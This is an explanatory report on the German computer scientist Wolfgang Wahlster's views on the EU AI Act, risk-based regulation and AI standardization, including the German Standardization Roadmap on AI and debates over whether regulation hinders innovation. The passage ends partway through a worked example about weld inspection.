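# Wolfgang Wahlster on EU AI regulation and the AI Act

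## Who is Wolfgang Wahlster, and what do the EU's AI rules require?

Wolfgang Wahlster (born 1953) is a German computer scientist who led the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for more than two decades and, from 2019, headed the steering group of Germany's roadmap for AI standards. Around the same time, the European Union moved from voluntary ethics guidelines for AI to a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Wahlster has commented, alone or with others, on the European Commission's plans for "trustworthy AI" and on the technical standards meant to support them. No direct quotation from him about the AI Act itself has been found, so any account of his view of the law is partly inference.

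### Career and offices

Saarland University appointed Wahlster to Germany's first chair of artificial intelligence in 1982, when he was 29, according to DFKI's *Professor Wolfgang Wahlster Honored with the Rudolf Diesel Medal 2025*. He researched dialogue systems, machine interpreting of spontaneous speech, and interfaces that combine speech with other channels. DFKI also credits him with coining the term "Industry 4.0" in 2010 for what it calls the fourth industrial revolution.

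Wahlster was a founding director of DFKI and chaired its executive board from 1997 to 2019, as Saarland University's *Wolfgang Wahlster awarded the Konrad Zuse Medal* (2025) reports. By 2019, the centre had more than 1,000 employees and over 100 spin-off companies, according to the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence's profile *Wolfgang Wahlster*. He has since advised DFKI's management as Chief Executive Advisor.

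DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. Its *Company Profile* lists the EU, federal ministries, the German states, the German Research Foundation and industrial partners as sources of funding. Ministries and companies both have delegates on its supervisory board, and DFKI currently lists Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft, BMW and Bosch among the companies. Its newsletter has also listed Google, Intel, NVIDIA and SAP as shareholders, alongside universities and the Fraunhofer Gesellschaft, a large German research organisation.

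Wahlster also did policy work through other bodies, including the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform"), a network that the federal research ministry founded in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. The platform says it has nearly 200 members from research, business and society, who write position papers on AI in working groups. Wahlster sits on its steering committee, according to DFKI's *Learning Systems Platform*. The committee has close ties to government. A membership list in acatech's *Lernende Systeme* names Anja Karliczek, then research minister, as one of the committee's two chairs.

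Wahlster's most relevant role here began on 1 August 2019, when the federal economics ministry and DIN, Germany's national standards body, founded a steering group for a German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence with him as its head. The group's 18 members came from companies such as IBM, Bosch and Siemens, from trade associations, research institutes, ministries, the Bundestag and a think tank, according to DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019). DIN introduced Wahlster as DFKI's Chief Executive Advisor, but its membership list has him under the steering committee of the Plattform Lernende Systeme and a colleague, Jana Koehler, under DFKI.

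The steering group's task was to structure the roadmap and to set the content and direction of the expert groups, which were open to people from industry, science, the public sector and civil society. DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE published the roadmap in 2020 and a second edition in 2022. Because expert groups wrote so much of it, its recommendations aren't Wahlster's own words, but they are evidence of what he was willing to preside over.

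### From ethics guidelines to a law

When Wahlster took over the steering group, the EU had not yet proposed an AI law. It had the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission had presented in April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability.

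The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 went further by suggesting mandatory requirements, though in principle only for high-risk applications, which would be identified by both their sector and their particular use. This left much unclear about which applications would count as high-risk. In October 2020, according to the Council of the EU, the heads of state and government asked the Commission for a "clear, objective definition" of high-risk systems. The Commission published its proposal for a regulation in April 2021.

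Negotiations took more than three years. The member states' governments settled their position in December 2022, the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached an informal agreement that December. According to European Sources Online, Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council did so on 21 May, and the Act was published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

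The roadmap's first edition appeared after the White Paper and before the proposal, and its second appeared while the proposal was still under negotiation. What Wahlster wrote for these editions therefore cannot be a judgment of the law that Parliament and Council finally adopted.

### Four levels of risk

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and it does so in proportion to the harm they might do. The European Commission describes four levels:

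| Level of risk | Example | What the Act does | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Bans the practice | 2 February 2025 |
| High | CV-sorting software for recruitment | Allows it on the market only if it meets set requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | Chatbots | Requires that people know they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | Adds no specific requirements | – |

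The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at the lowest risk level. Even at this level, all providers and deployers have a general duty to support the AI literacy of their staff. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

At the top of the scale, the Act now prohibits nine practices. The ninth prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this prohibition to the Act. It also postponed the high-risk rules to the date in the table, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

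### How a system becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

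Since the amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, the area of product law closest to Wahlster's work on Industry 4.0. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The use route depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A system intended for one of the listed uses is high-risk by default. Its provider can escape that status by showing that the system poses no significant risk of harm, because it does one of the following:

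- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, absent proper human review
- prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else makes

A tool that only converts job applications into a common file format could plausibly qualify for the first exemption, but software that ranks the applicants could not. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system.

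The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data to limit discriminatory results, build in logging so that others can trace what the system did, and write detailed technical documentation. It must also give deployers clear information, make human oversight possible, and ensure a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It needs a quality management system and, once the product is on sale, a system for monitoring it. Deployers must ensure human oversight in practice, and both providers and deployers must report serious incidents. Several of these duties have clear precedents in the 2019 guidelines, but authorities will be able to enforce the duties once the high-risk rules apply.

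### Separate rules for general-purpose AI models

Rules based on intended use are hard to apply to a large language model, which has no single use. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Negotiators added this chapter, which was not in the April 2021 proposal.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must meet transparency and copyright obligations, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training. If a model is so capable or widely used that it may pose systemic risks, its provider must also assess and mitigate them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

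Both sets of rules can apply to the same company. If a firm builds recruitment software on a language model, the general-purpose chapter covers the model and the high-risk rules cover the recruitment software.

### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

The high-risk duties are broad. They require "appropriate human oversight", for example, but do not specify what a personnel officer using recruitment software must be able to see on the screen, or when that officer must be able to overrule a ranking. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. This method comes from product safety law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an article in Internet Policy Review, contrasts it with the EU's approach in the General Data Protection Regulation and its other recent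 digital laws.

Taking human oversight as the example, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards implies the following sequence:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies, stating which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Human oversight is one of them; others include risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.
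2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies, which in Germany means DIN and DKE. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission compares it with the Act. If the standard accurately reflects the legal requirements, the Commission has a reference to it published in the Official Journal of the European Union, and an annex to the standard shows which clause answers to which requirement.
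5. From then on, a system that complies with the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must take it to meet the legal requirement unless they can show otherwise.

A German roadmap can identify gaps and set priorities for the experts DIN and DKE send to Brussels. But it has no formal place in this sequence, and following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a firm that follows a standard on human oversight has not shown that its training data complies. A respected standard doesn't necessarily qualify, either. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, helps organisations set up AI management systems, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match those of the quality management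 system the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard.

### What happens if a maker does not use the standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary. *Recital 121* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes compliance with them as "a means" for providers to demonstrate conformity. The maker of the recruitment software may instead design its own form of human oversight and show in its technical documentation that this satisfies the law, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and some legal certainty.

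If suitable standards are missing, late or too weak on fundamental rights, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself as an exceptional fallback. These carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. A provider can also depart from them, but under the European Commission's *Article 41* it must then justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

How much the choice matters in practice depends on the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, with or without harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out stricter rules for biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may either assess its own system or go to a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national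 authority. A provider that has applied them only in part, or not at all, must submit its quality management system and technical documentation to a notified body.

A similar rule applies to AI in regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed the harmonised standards for that product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip the check only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

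## Does he think EU rules hold back European innovation?

Wahlster thinks overregulation holds back innovation, and by 2024 he was presenting this as a disadvantage for German AI companies. But in the statements traced for this report, he does not blame the AI Act, the White Paper or EU data protection law. He has also supported bans on some uses of AI, and most of the obstacles he describes have little to do with regulation.

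### 2020: no certificates for recipe chatbots

His earliest traced statement on the subject comes from a joint interview with Tanja Rückert, then head of Bosch's building technology division, in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Was kann KI, was soll KI, was darf KI?*. The interview appeared in a progress report that the platform announced in *KI gestalten* (2020) on 1 December 2020, a little over nine months after the White Paper and almost five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

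The interviewer asked Wahlster whether consumers needed a binding seal for AI. He replied that civil society was demanding certificates for risky AI products, but that overregulation "would be wrong", since it makes no sense to certify every chatbot that recommends recipes. He wanted no regulation of such applications if possible, because rules would make innovation harder. But he wanted absolute bans on some uses, such as non-medical brain stimulation that makes people act against their will. He also called AI weapons that select their own victims unethical. He based these limits on values that Germany and Europe share, including human dignity and self-determination.

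The AI Act later came close to what he wanted for the recipe chatbot. It requires no certificate for such a chatbot, but users must know that they are dealing with a machine.

At the time, Wahlster thought Germany was setting the right course for AI research and development, and he said its public funding compared well with other countries'. But he wanted the state to take more risks and to let public bodies choose the most innovative bid instead of the cheapest. He said American and Chinese agencies already did this, often to the benefit of AI start-ups.

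He also thought Germany had already lost to Amazon and Alibaba, which dominated AI for online retail, but he did not attribute this to regulation. He saw no point in investing heavily in that field, because Germany could no longer catch up with the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud computing services. But he put Germany two to three years ahead of the United States and China in industrial AI.

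In the interview, Rückert, not Wahlster, called for a regulatory "balance" between promoting innovation and protecting people. She also said that high privacy standards could become a selling point for German AI, as long as they did not lead to overregulation.

### 2022: the foreword to the roadmap

The second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* appeared in December 2022, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Wahlster signed its foreword with Christoph Winterhalter, chairman of DIN's executive board. The foreword shows what he was willing to endorse, but the wording may not be his.

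The two men start with that year's economic crisis: high energy costs, inflation, and supply chains disrupted by the pandemic and Russia's war against Ukraine. They argue that AI could quickly help with some of this, but only if access to the necessary data is "facilitated and not blocked in a way that hinders innovation", which is the most direct complaint about an obstacle in the foreword.

They don't say who or what is blocking the data. Privacy law may be one cause, but a manufacturer may also lack data because another company refuses to share it or because nobody has collected it in a usable form. These problems need different remedies. The roadmap's expert groups recommended data infrastructure and standards for data quality. The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz (Commission on Competition and AI), a German government commission, treated access partly as a competition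 problem and called in its *Abschlussbericht* for non-discriminatory access to data and computing power. One can therefore agree with Wahlster and Winterhalter about data without wanting to weaken data protection.

They are much more positive about German research, describing a "golden age" for German AI researchers, with permanent funding for competence centres and 100 newly filled professorships. They write that even the American and Chinese governments hardly offer as many long-term funding opportunities relative to population. They also consider Germany "still the clear leader" in industrial AI and say that colleagues in the United States and China confirm this.

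Their evidence for the lead in industrial AI is mostly about robots. They say that Germany has the highest robot density in Europe and that German companies were the first to market collaborative robots, which work alongside people. This supports a claim to strength in robotics better than a claim to lead industrial AI as a whole. Both signatories also had an interest in the conclusion, since one advised a research centre that does industrial AI and the other ran a standards body.

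They see the problem as getting research into use, particularly in small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. They want standards and certification to help by giving companies legal certainty and making investments safer. They also hope that standards will make the "often critical" public debate about AI risks more objective, so that hesitant managers invest more.

Finally, they accept that other countries lead in some areas, "mostly for a very good reason". They write that Germany does not work on AI for the surveillance of civilians, and that it neither wants nor publicly funds research on fully autonomous weapons or on AI for personalised advertising that follows people everywhere online. So they can't think that every lag behind the United States or China is a policy failure.

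Neither man mentions the AI Act in the foreword, although the roadmap's introduction discusses it at length. Robert Habeck, then economics minister, endorsed the Act in a separate greeting at the front of the roadmap, writing that the government wanted to use it to create a legal framework that promotes responsible development and builds trust. Wahlster's silence isn't evidence that he agreed or disagreed.

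### 2023 and 2024: an "unfair race"

In November 2023, a month before negotiators reached their informal agreement on the Act, London Speaker Bureau published *Interview with Wolfgang Wahlster*, a short summary of a conversation with him. According to the summary, he discussed regulation, the forms it might take, and the limits he personally thinks AI should have. He may have commented on the Act by name, but the summary doesn't include his answers, and no recording or transcript has turned up.

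His strongest known warning came on 18 September 2024, seven weeks after the Act entered into force. He gave the evening keynote at an event on AI in the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized businesses, according to the invitation in DIN's *Dialog-Veranstaltung* (2024). One of his slides, in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wahlster, 2024), is titled "Overregulation harms innovation by German AI companies: an unfair race" (translated from German) and sets German AI entrepreneurs against American and Chinese hyperscalers.

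This goes further than the 2020 interview, where he said that overregulation *would* be wrong. Here he writes that it does harm. The title could still be a general maxim, but "an unfair race" suggests that he saw German companies as already disadvantaged. Given the date, many in the audience probably thought of the AI Act, and he may have meant it too. But the text of the slides doesn't name any law, and there is no record of what he said while showing them.

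The preceding slide suggests that the talk was not a case against regulation in general. It shows a pyramid of AI applications ordered by the harm they could do, with no special measures at the bottom and full or partial bans at the top. For dangerous applications in between, its examples include official approval before use and a live interface for regulators to monitor the system continuously. The AI Act is more lenient on both points, since providers assess most Annex III systems themselves and regulators get no live feed. Wahlster may not have endorsed every example on the slide, but he chose to present a scheme that allows strict rules.

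Antonio Krüger, a later head of DFKI, has given similar warnings, but these are separate evidence. He discussed the AI Act by name in an article with a section headed "Regulation helps, overregulation harms", which is very close to the wording of Wahlster's slide. In an earlier interview with Visser (2022), *Antonio Krüger*, headlined "Regulation must not stifle innovation", he also said that the law could make Europe a pioneer worldwide.

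People at DFKI also differ in emphasis. Daniel Sonntag, a research director there, told the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's informatics society, in 2026 that regulation shouldn't be seen only as a brake. He argued that good regulation allows time to develop security measures and ways of testing AI systems. Krüger's views are therefore a poor guide to what Wahlster thinks of the Act.

### Against regulation, or against particular obstacles?

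Wahlster's statements seem to oppose particular obstacles rather than regulation in general. Almost nobody favours overregulation, so the word means little unless the speaker explains where it begins. His one clear example is compulsory certification for harmless chatbots, which the Act doesn't require. There is no known statement from him on harder cases, such as whether the Act places too heavy a burden on a company that sells recruitment software.

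The "unfair race" is a broader complaint, and the AI Act is a less obvious cause of it. The Act also binds American and Chinese providers when they sell in the EU, so a German start-up and a hyperscaler offering the same recruitment tool there face the same basic requirements.

The race could still be unfair in two ways. Technical documentation and a quality management system cost money regardless of how many copies a company sells, and a hyperscaler can spread this cost over far more customers. A foreign company can also develop and sell its product at home before it has to meet European rules, while a German start-up will often look for its first customers in the EU. Both effects are plausible, but their size would have to be measured, and the slide contains no figures.

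The Act can't explain the whole gap. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the law, Wahlster already considered the race in online retail lost. Another of his 2024 slides lists AI chip clusters and machine-learning software among the areas the United States concentrates on. Lighter European rules alone would not give a German start-up either of these.

Wahlster sees Germany's strength in industrial AI, where the effect of the Act should vary a lot between products. Software that plans production runs will usually fall outside the high-risk categories. Because of the 2026 amendment, AI that controls a safety function in a robot will mostly have to meet requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead. But a system that assists factory workers could become high-risk if the employer also uses it to evaluate their performance, since employment is one of the sensitive areas in Annex III.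 Anyone who claims that EU rules hold back German industrial AI would have to specify which of these products they mean.

### Does the AI Act slow innovation?

Some German industrialists have been much more explicit than Wahlster. In June 2025 Stefan Hartung, the chief executive of Bosch, said that Europe was "unnecessarily delaying its AI future with excessive regulation", as Techzine's *Bosch CEO warns Europe is regulating the future of AI to death* reports. He blamed bureaucracy and strict but vague requirements, and wanted legislators to focus on the most important points. According to Techzine, Bosch holds more AI patents than any other company in Europe, so it has a lot of relevant experience, but it would also have to bear the costs of regulation.

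Bosch still planned to invest another €2.5 billion in AI by the end of 2027. The rules had therefore not driven the company out of AI, but this doesn't refute Hartung, because Bosch might have invested more under lighter rules.

Complaints that the rules are too strict differ from complaints that they are too vague, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. A company that can't tell what "appropriate human oversight" means needs more detail, while one that finds the duty too expensive needs fewer requirements or an exemption. Cutting the text of the law might help the second company but leave the first as uncertain as before.

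Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2025 study *Simplifying European AI Regulation* examined these practical problems through 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. It covered compliance costs, overlaps between the Act and other laws, the position of small firms, and the benefits that participants saw in the rules. Many of the problems it describes concern putting the Act into practice. Standards and guidelines were arriving slowly, many member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities, and it was unclear in several areas how national and European bodies would work together. According to the study, these problems could result in different conditions in different countries.

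Overlap is easiest to see in a medical device that contains AI. Its maker already has to meet the risk management and documentation requirements of EU medical device law, and the AI Act adds requirements on some of the same subjects. The maker may be able to use one file for both if the requirements are compatible, but otherwise has to do similar work twice, which is harder for a firm with one compliance officer than for a firm with fifty. The 2026 amendment was partly a response to this kind of problem, at least for machinery.

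The study's interviews are a good way to find out where companies get stuck, but such a small group can't show how many products the Act has delayed or prevented, or whether its benefits outweigh its costs. The high-risk requirements did not apply in 2025 and still don't, so participants could report what it cost to prepare and what they expected, but nobody had experience of selling a product under these rules. Hartung's warning wasn't based on such experience either.

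Defenders of the Act argue that it will help European companies. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, said in San Francisco in April 2026 that the Act provides the "guardrails" needed to build trust, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026). The EU hopes to attract investment with rules that are stricter than America's but stable and the same in every member state. In the United States, rules differ from state to state.

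Andreas Hauser of AIQURIS and Wolfgang Hildesheim of IBM made the argument about trust at the same event, the day after Wahlster showed his "unfair race" slide. They predicted that trustworthy AI would become the EU's competitive advantage, and in *EU AI ACT und Normen* they compared this with food labelling. Shoppers can't test what is in a packet, so a reliable label makes them more willing to buy it. A hospital choosing diagnostic software is in a similar position.

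Wahlster accepts much of this reasoning. In 2020 he said that the successful use of AI always depends on people's trust, and that certification matters to industry because it can protect companies from liability for faulty systems. But trust is a competitive advantage only if customers prefer the regulated product or will pay more for it, and neither Brunner's remarks nor the label analogy shows that they do.

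The argument about uniformity is stronger, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state and spares companies from dealing with 27 national AI laws. But the delays that the Bertelsmann Stiftung study describes put uniform enforcement at risk. The rules have also been less stable than Brunner's argument suggests. In 2026, the year he made it, the EU postponed the high-risk rules and changed which products they cover. The postponement gave companies that were behind more time, but those that had prepared for the original date had already spent the money.

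## What does he want risk classes and standards to do?

Wahlster wants AI applications that could do more harm to face stricter outside checks, and he wants technical standards to define those checks. He has set out both ideas under his own name. The roadmap's expert groups did most of the work on its certification programme, although he helped to approve it.

### Explanations and exports

When work on the roadmap began in October 2019, Wahlster promised an overview of existing standards and a list of missing ones in order of urgency. He stressed the quality, traceability, explainability and reliability of AI, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), a joint press release by the economics ministry (BMWi) and DIN.

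He gave one reason in the 2020 interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, saying that people will trust only systems that can explain the decisions they propose. The training data must also be free of errors and prejudice and come from trustworthy sources.

Deep learning, the leading AI technology of the time, could not easily meet this demand. Wahlster (2021) listed "weak explanation capabilities" among its open problems in *The German AI Standardization Roadmap*, the slides of a keynote in Lübeck. He presented hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with explicitly represented knowledge, as the most advanced phase of AI research. A strict standard for explainability would probably favour such systems.

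His other reason was economic. In the interview he said that whoever sets the standards for AI will later dominate the market. According to DIN's *AI* (2020), he said when the first edition of the roadmap came out in November 2020 that standards would help turn Germany's AI research into products "which can become export hits for our economy".

This could work for a small manufacturer whose foreign customers already accept a standard, because the manufacturer would not have to prove its product's quality from scratch in every country. But a standard used only in Germany would add to an exporter's costs. The roadmap's experts therefore wanted to take German proposals to the European and international standards bodies.

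### A pyramid with five levels

About 300 experts in seven working groups contributed to the first edition. They adopted a "criticality pyramid" from the Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body to the German government. It sorts applications by their potential for harm, and the measures become stricter from level to level. DIN and DKE illustrate it with general examples and, separately, with machine translation:

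| Level | Potential for harm | Measures | General example | Translation example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None or minimal | No special measures | Anomaly detection in industrial production | Private emails and chats |
| 2 | Some | Disclosure and checks after the fact | Dynamic pricing | Public news portals |
| 3 | Regular or considerable | Also, for example, approval before use | Automatic credit allocation | Technical manuals |
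| 4 | Substantial | Also, for example, continuous monitoring by regulators | AI-based medical diagnosis | Contracts and doctors' letters |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Full or partial ban | Autonomous weapons | Testimony in court |

The translation example adds a common measure of quality, BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a machine translation with those in human translations of the same text and gives a score of up to 100. The pyramid sets minimum scores that rise from 35 to 45 as the potential for harm grows. In 2020 even the best systems scored just above the highest minimum.

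The roadmap recognizes that BLEU is a crude measure of translation quality. It counts matching words but doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. A translated contract could score well even if a misplaced "not" reversed a party's obligations.

This is the part of the roadmap one can most confidently attribute to Wahlster. He described a similar pyramid in the 2020 interview and was still showing one in 2024, though he didn't invent the pyramid himself. His 2021 slides present the translation example under the heading "risk-adaptive regulation", with no certification requirements at the bottom and a ban at the top. In the foreword to the first edition, which they both signed, he and Winterhalter also call for research into "risk-adapted certification".

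Another of the 2021 slides classifies traffic-sign recognition software by method, capabilities and criticality, and contrasts a conventional garbage truck with an autonomous vehicle. The point is presumably that the same software needs stricter certification in the autonomous vehicle, where no human driver can correct a misread sign.

The AI Act leaves the required accuracy to standards instead of setting a minimum score for each level of risk. Under Wahlster's version, a developer would know in advance what score the product needs, and a regulator could repeat the test. But this works only for tasks with a good metric, and someone has to revise the thresholds as the technology improves. If he meant the example of court testimony literally, he would also ban some uses that the Act permits.

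Wahlster was already complaining about an "unfair race" before his 2024 slide, in the keynote on 16 June 2021, about two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. A slide headed "Regulation must not hamper innovation of European AI companies" describes an unfair hurdle race against American and Chinese hyperscalers, with the labels standards, ethics, regulation, data protection and access to data.

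These labels are probably the hurdles. If so, he included data protection, without naming a particular law, and standards, half a year after publishing a roadmap that called for more of them. His two positions on standards are compatible if he thinks standards help companies only when they are few, clear and cheap enough to follow. The slide doesn't show where he would set those limits.

### "Trusted AI" and the criticality check

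The first edition's five main recommendations cover data models that let different companies' AI systems work together, an umbrella standard for AI security, a criticality check, a certification programme called "Trusted AI", and the use of practical cases to find out which standards are missing.

The criticality check is a quick first test of whether a system could cause ethical conflicts. The experts were mainly concerned about learning systems that make decisions about people, their property or their access to scarce resources. Developers of other systems would not have to meet transparency and traceability requirements. The experts hoped this would answer the accusation of "ethical red taping". Wahlster's recipe chatbot, for example, could be formally exempted from certification.

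They gave "Trusted AI" the highest priority. A standard sets requirements and certification confirms that a product meets them, as the think tank interface explains in *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?*. In 2020 the experts saw a lack of reliable tests on which to base certificates for AI. They proposed a national programme that would:

1. choose concrete applications and try out principles for testing them
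2. run pilot tests
3. derive standards from the results
4. introduce these standards into international standardisation.

Some tests would examine the product for reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety, and others would examine how the provider manages its work. The experts thought this could give Germany the world's first AI certification programme. DIN later listed a project called "Zertifizierte KI" ("Certified AI") as the response to this recommendation.

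Starting with pilot tests was sensible, because a committee that writes requirements first may include some that nobody can measure. In his 2021 slides, for example, Wahlster says that medical devices containing AI must have no discrimination in their training data and no "pseudo-correlations", meaning patterns that don't reflect a real cause. A tester can look for such faults, but it is very hard to prove that a system has none.

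The steering group, which Wahlster chaired, adopted the recommendations by consensus at a closed meeting with the heads of the working groups, so he was at least willing to accept them. His colleagues on the steering committee of the Plattform Lernende Systeme took a similar position. According to the science news service idw, the committee's members supported certification in a joint position paper but wanted to avoid overregulation, so that certification would not hold back innovation.

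Some of the people behind these recommendations came from organisations that would gain work and money from a large certification programme. Wahlster named the testing company TÜV, the Federal Office for Information Security, Fraunhofer and his own institute, DFKI, as examples of future "AI certification hubs". People from the TÜV association and the other three organisations, who know a lot about testing, were members or permanent guests of the steering group.

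### The second edition: one programme for all kinds of AI

More than 570 experts worked on the second edition, which identifies 116 standardisation needs and makes six main recommendations. Besides a certification programme, they call for:

- data infrastructure and standards for data quality
- attention to the people who use an AI system or are affected by it, from design to operation
- rules for reassessing medical AI that keeps learning after approval
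- safe and trustworthy AI in transport
- common data standards for efficient and sustainable AI.

Only some of the 116 needs are work for standards bodies. A later summary by DIN counts 122, apparently because it adds the six recommendations, and assigns 88 of them to standardisation. Others concern legislation or research.

Wahlster's responsibility for this edition is harder to judge because a new coordination group replaced the steering group in May 2021, and the roadmap lists him among the new group's 17 members without naming a chair. But he published the edition with Winterhalter and signed the foreword, and the group again approved the recommendations by consensus.

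In the first recommendation, the experts developed the idea of "Trusted AI" into a "horizontal" programme, which would apply to AI in every sector. They wanted standards bodies to agree on test criteria, methods and acceptable evidence for AI products, systems and management systems. DIN's *Recommendations for Action for AI Standardization*, a summary of the roadmap, describes a general quality standard on which individual industries could build their own tests.

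The experts asked the federal government to pay for a certification procedure that would qualify for international accreditation. They also wanted it to fund experts' work on standards committees and research into gaps in testing. One gap is how to combine test results. A speech recogniser and a translation program may each pass their tests but fail when combined, because the translation program has only been given clean text and the recogniser produces text with errors.

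DIN and DKE justify the programme by saying that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act requires one. This overstates the requirement, since providers can assess their own systems for most uses listed in Annex III. An independent certificate might still persuade a sceptical customer, but these providers don't need one to sell their products.

### What the expert groups thought of the draft AI Act

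The second edition describes the draft AI Act and its four risk classes in detail. The expert groups wrote this account, and Wahlster signed none of it. The groups were mostly positive about the draft. They expected uniform rules to create legal certainty across Europe, and they thought the risk-based approach could limit dangers without slowing down low-risk applications.

They also noted that the draft sorts systems mainly by industry or area of application, and they thought the risks of specific products needed closer examination. They found the definition of AI too broad and imprecise. It included statistical and search methods as well as machine learning.

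They also worried about overlap with other laws. A maker of medical devices might need two notified bodies if the one it already used could not assess compliance with the AI Act. If the transition period was too short, there might not be enough notified bodies.

The experts liked the draft's reliance on harmonised standards, which they expected to make approval faster, more reliable and more uniform. But committees need time to reach a consensus, so the experts wanted transition periods long enough for all the relevant standards to be ready before the law became binding.

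They were much more critical of the "common specifications" that the Commission could write itself. They feared a parallel system with competing technical requirements, less openness and less industry expertise, so they wanted the Commission to use this power only as a last resort. DIN and DKE had an obvious interest in this position because their job is to write standards. Their argument about expertise is still reasonable, but the Commission needs a credible fallback. Without one, slow standards committees could leave companies with legal duties and no agreed way to meet them, or put pressure on lawmakers to postpone those duties.

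The account also gives standards a larger role than the adopted Act does. According to the roadmap, the provider of any stand-alone high-risk system needs a notified body if harmonised standards don't exist or the provider hasn't applied them in full. The adopted Act applies this rule only to biometric systems.

### Can standards replace the law?

In the 2022 foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter expect certified standards to bring legal certainty, safer investments, interoperability and a more objective public debate. These benefits depend on the law to different degrees.

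Interoperability depends least on the AI Act. If two manufacturers use the same format for their machines' data, the machines can exchange it with or without the Act. Wahlster has long experience with this kind of standard through his work on Industry 4.0.

Safer investment depends somewhat more on the law, because the investment is only safe if legislators don't later require something the test didn't cover. Still, a company can budget for a known test more easily than for a vague requirement, and customers may value the certificate even if no law mentions it.

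Legal certainty depends almost entirely on the law. A certificate protects a company only if legislators give it legal effect or a court accepts it as evidence. A certificate based on a purely German standard, for example, would not give an AI system the AI Act's presumption of conformity. When Wahlster said in 2020 that certification could protect companies from liability for faulty systems, he also assumed that a liability law exists.

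A good test can settle public debate about how often a system makes mistakes, but not about how many mistakes are acceptable or whether anyone should use the system at all. The first edition acknowledged this, stating that society and politics must define what is ethical and that technical standards can help put those values into practice.

They also wrote that standards can relieve legislators of some work, which is plausible for technical detail. But Wahlster's pyramid includes bans and compulsory approval, and DIN can't impose either. Even the criticality check needs a legal basis, since a standards committee can't exempt a developer from a legal obligation. His model therefore needs legislation, though he would like it to leave harmless applications unregulated.

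### Two examples: welds and job applicants

AI software that checks a factory's camera images for faulty welds looks like anomaly detection in industrial production, which belongs to level 1 of the roadmap's pyramid. It would have to meet quality requirements but would not need a risk assessment.

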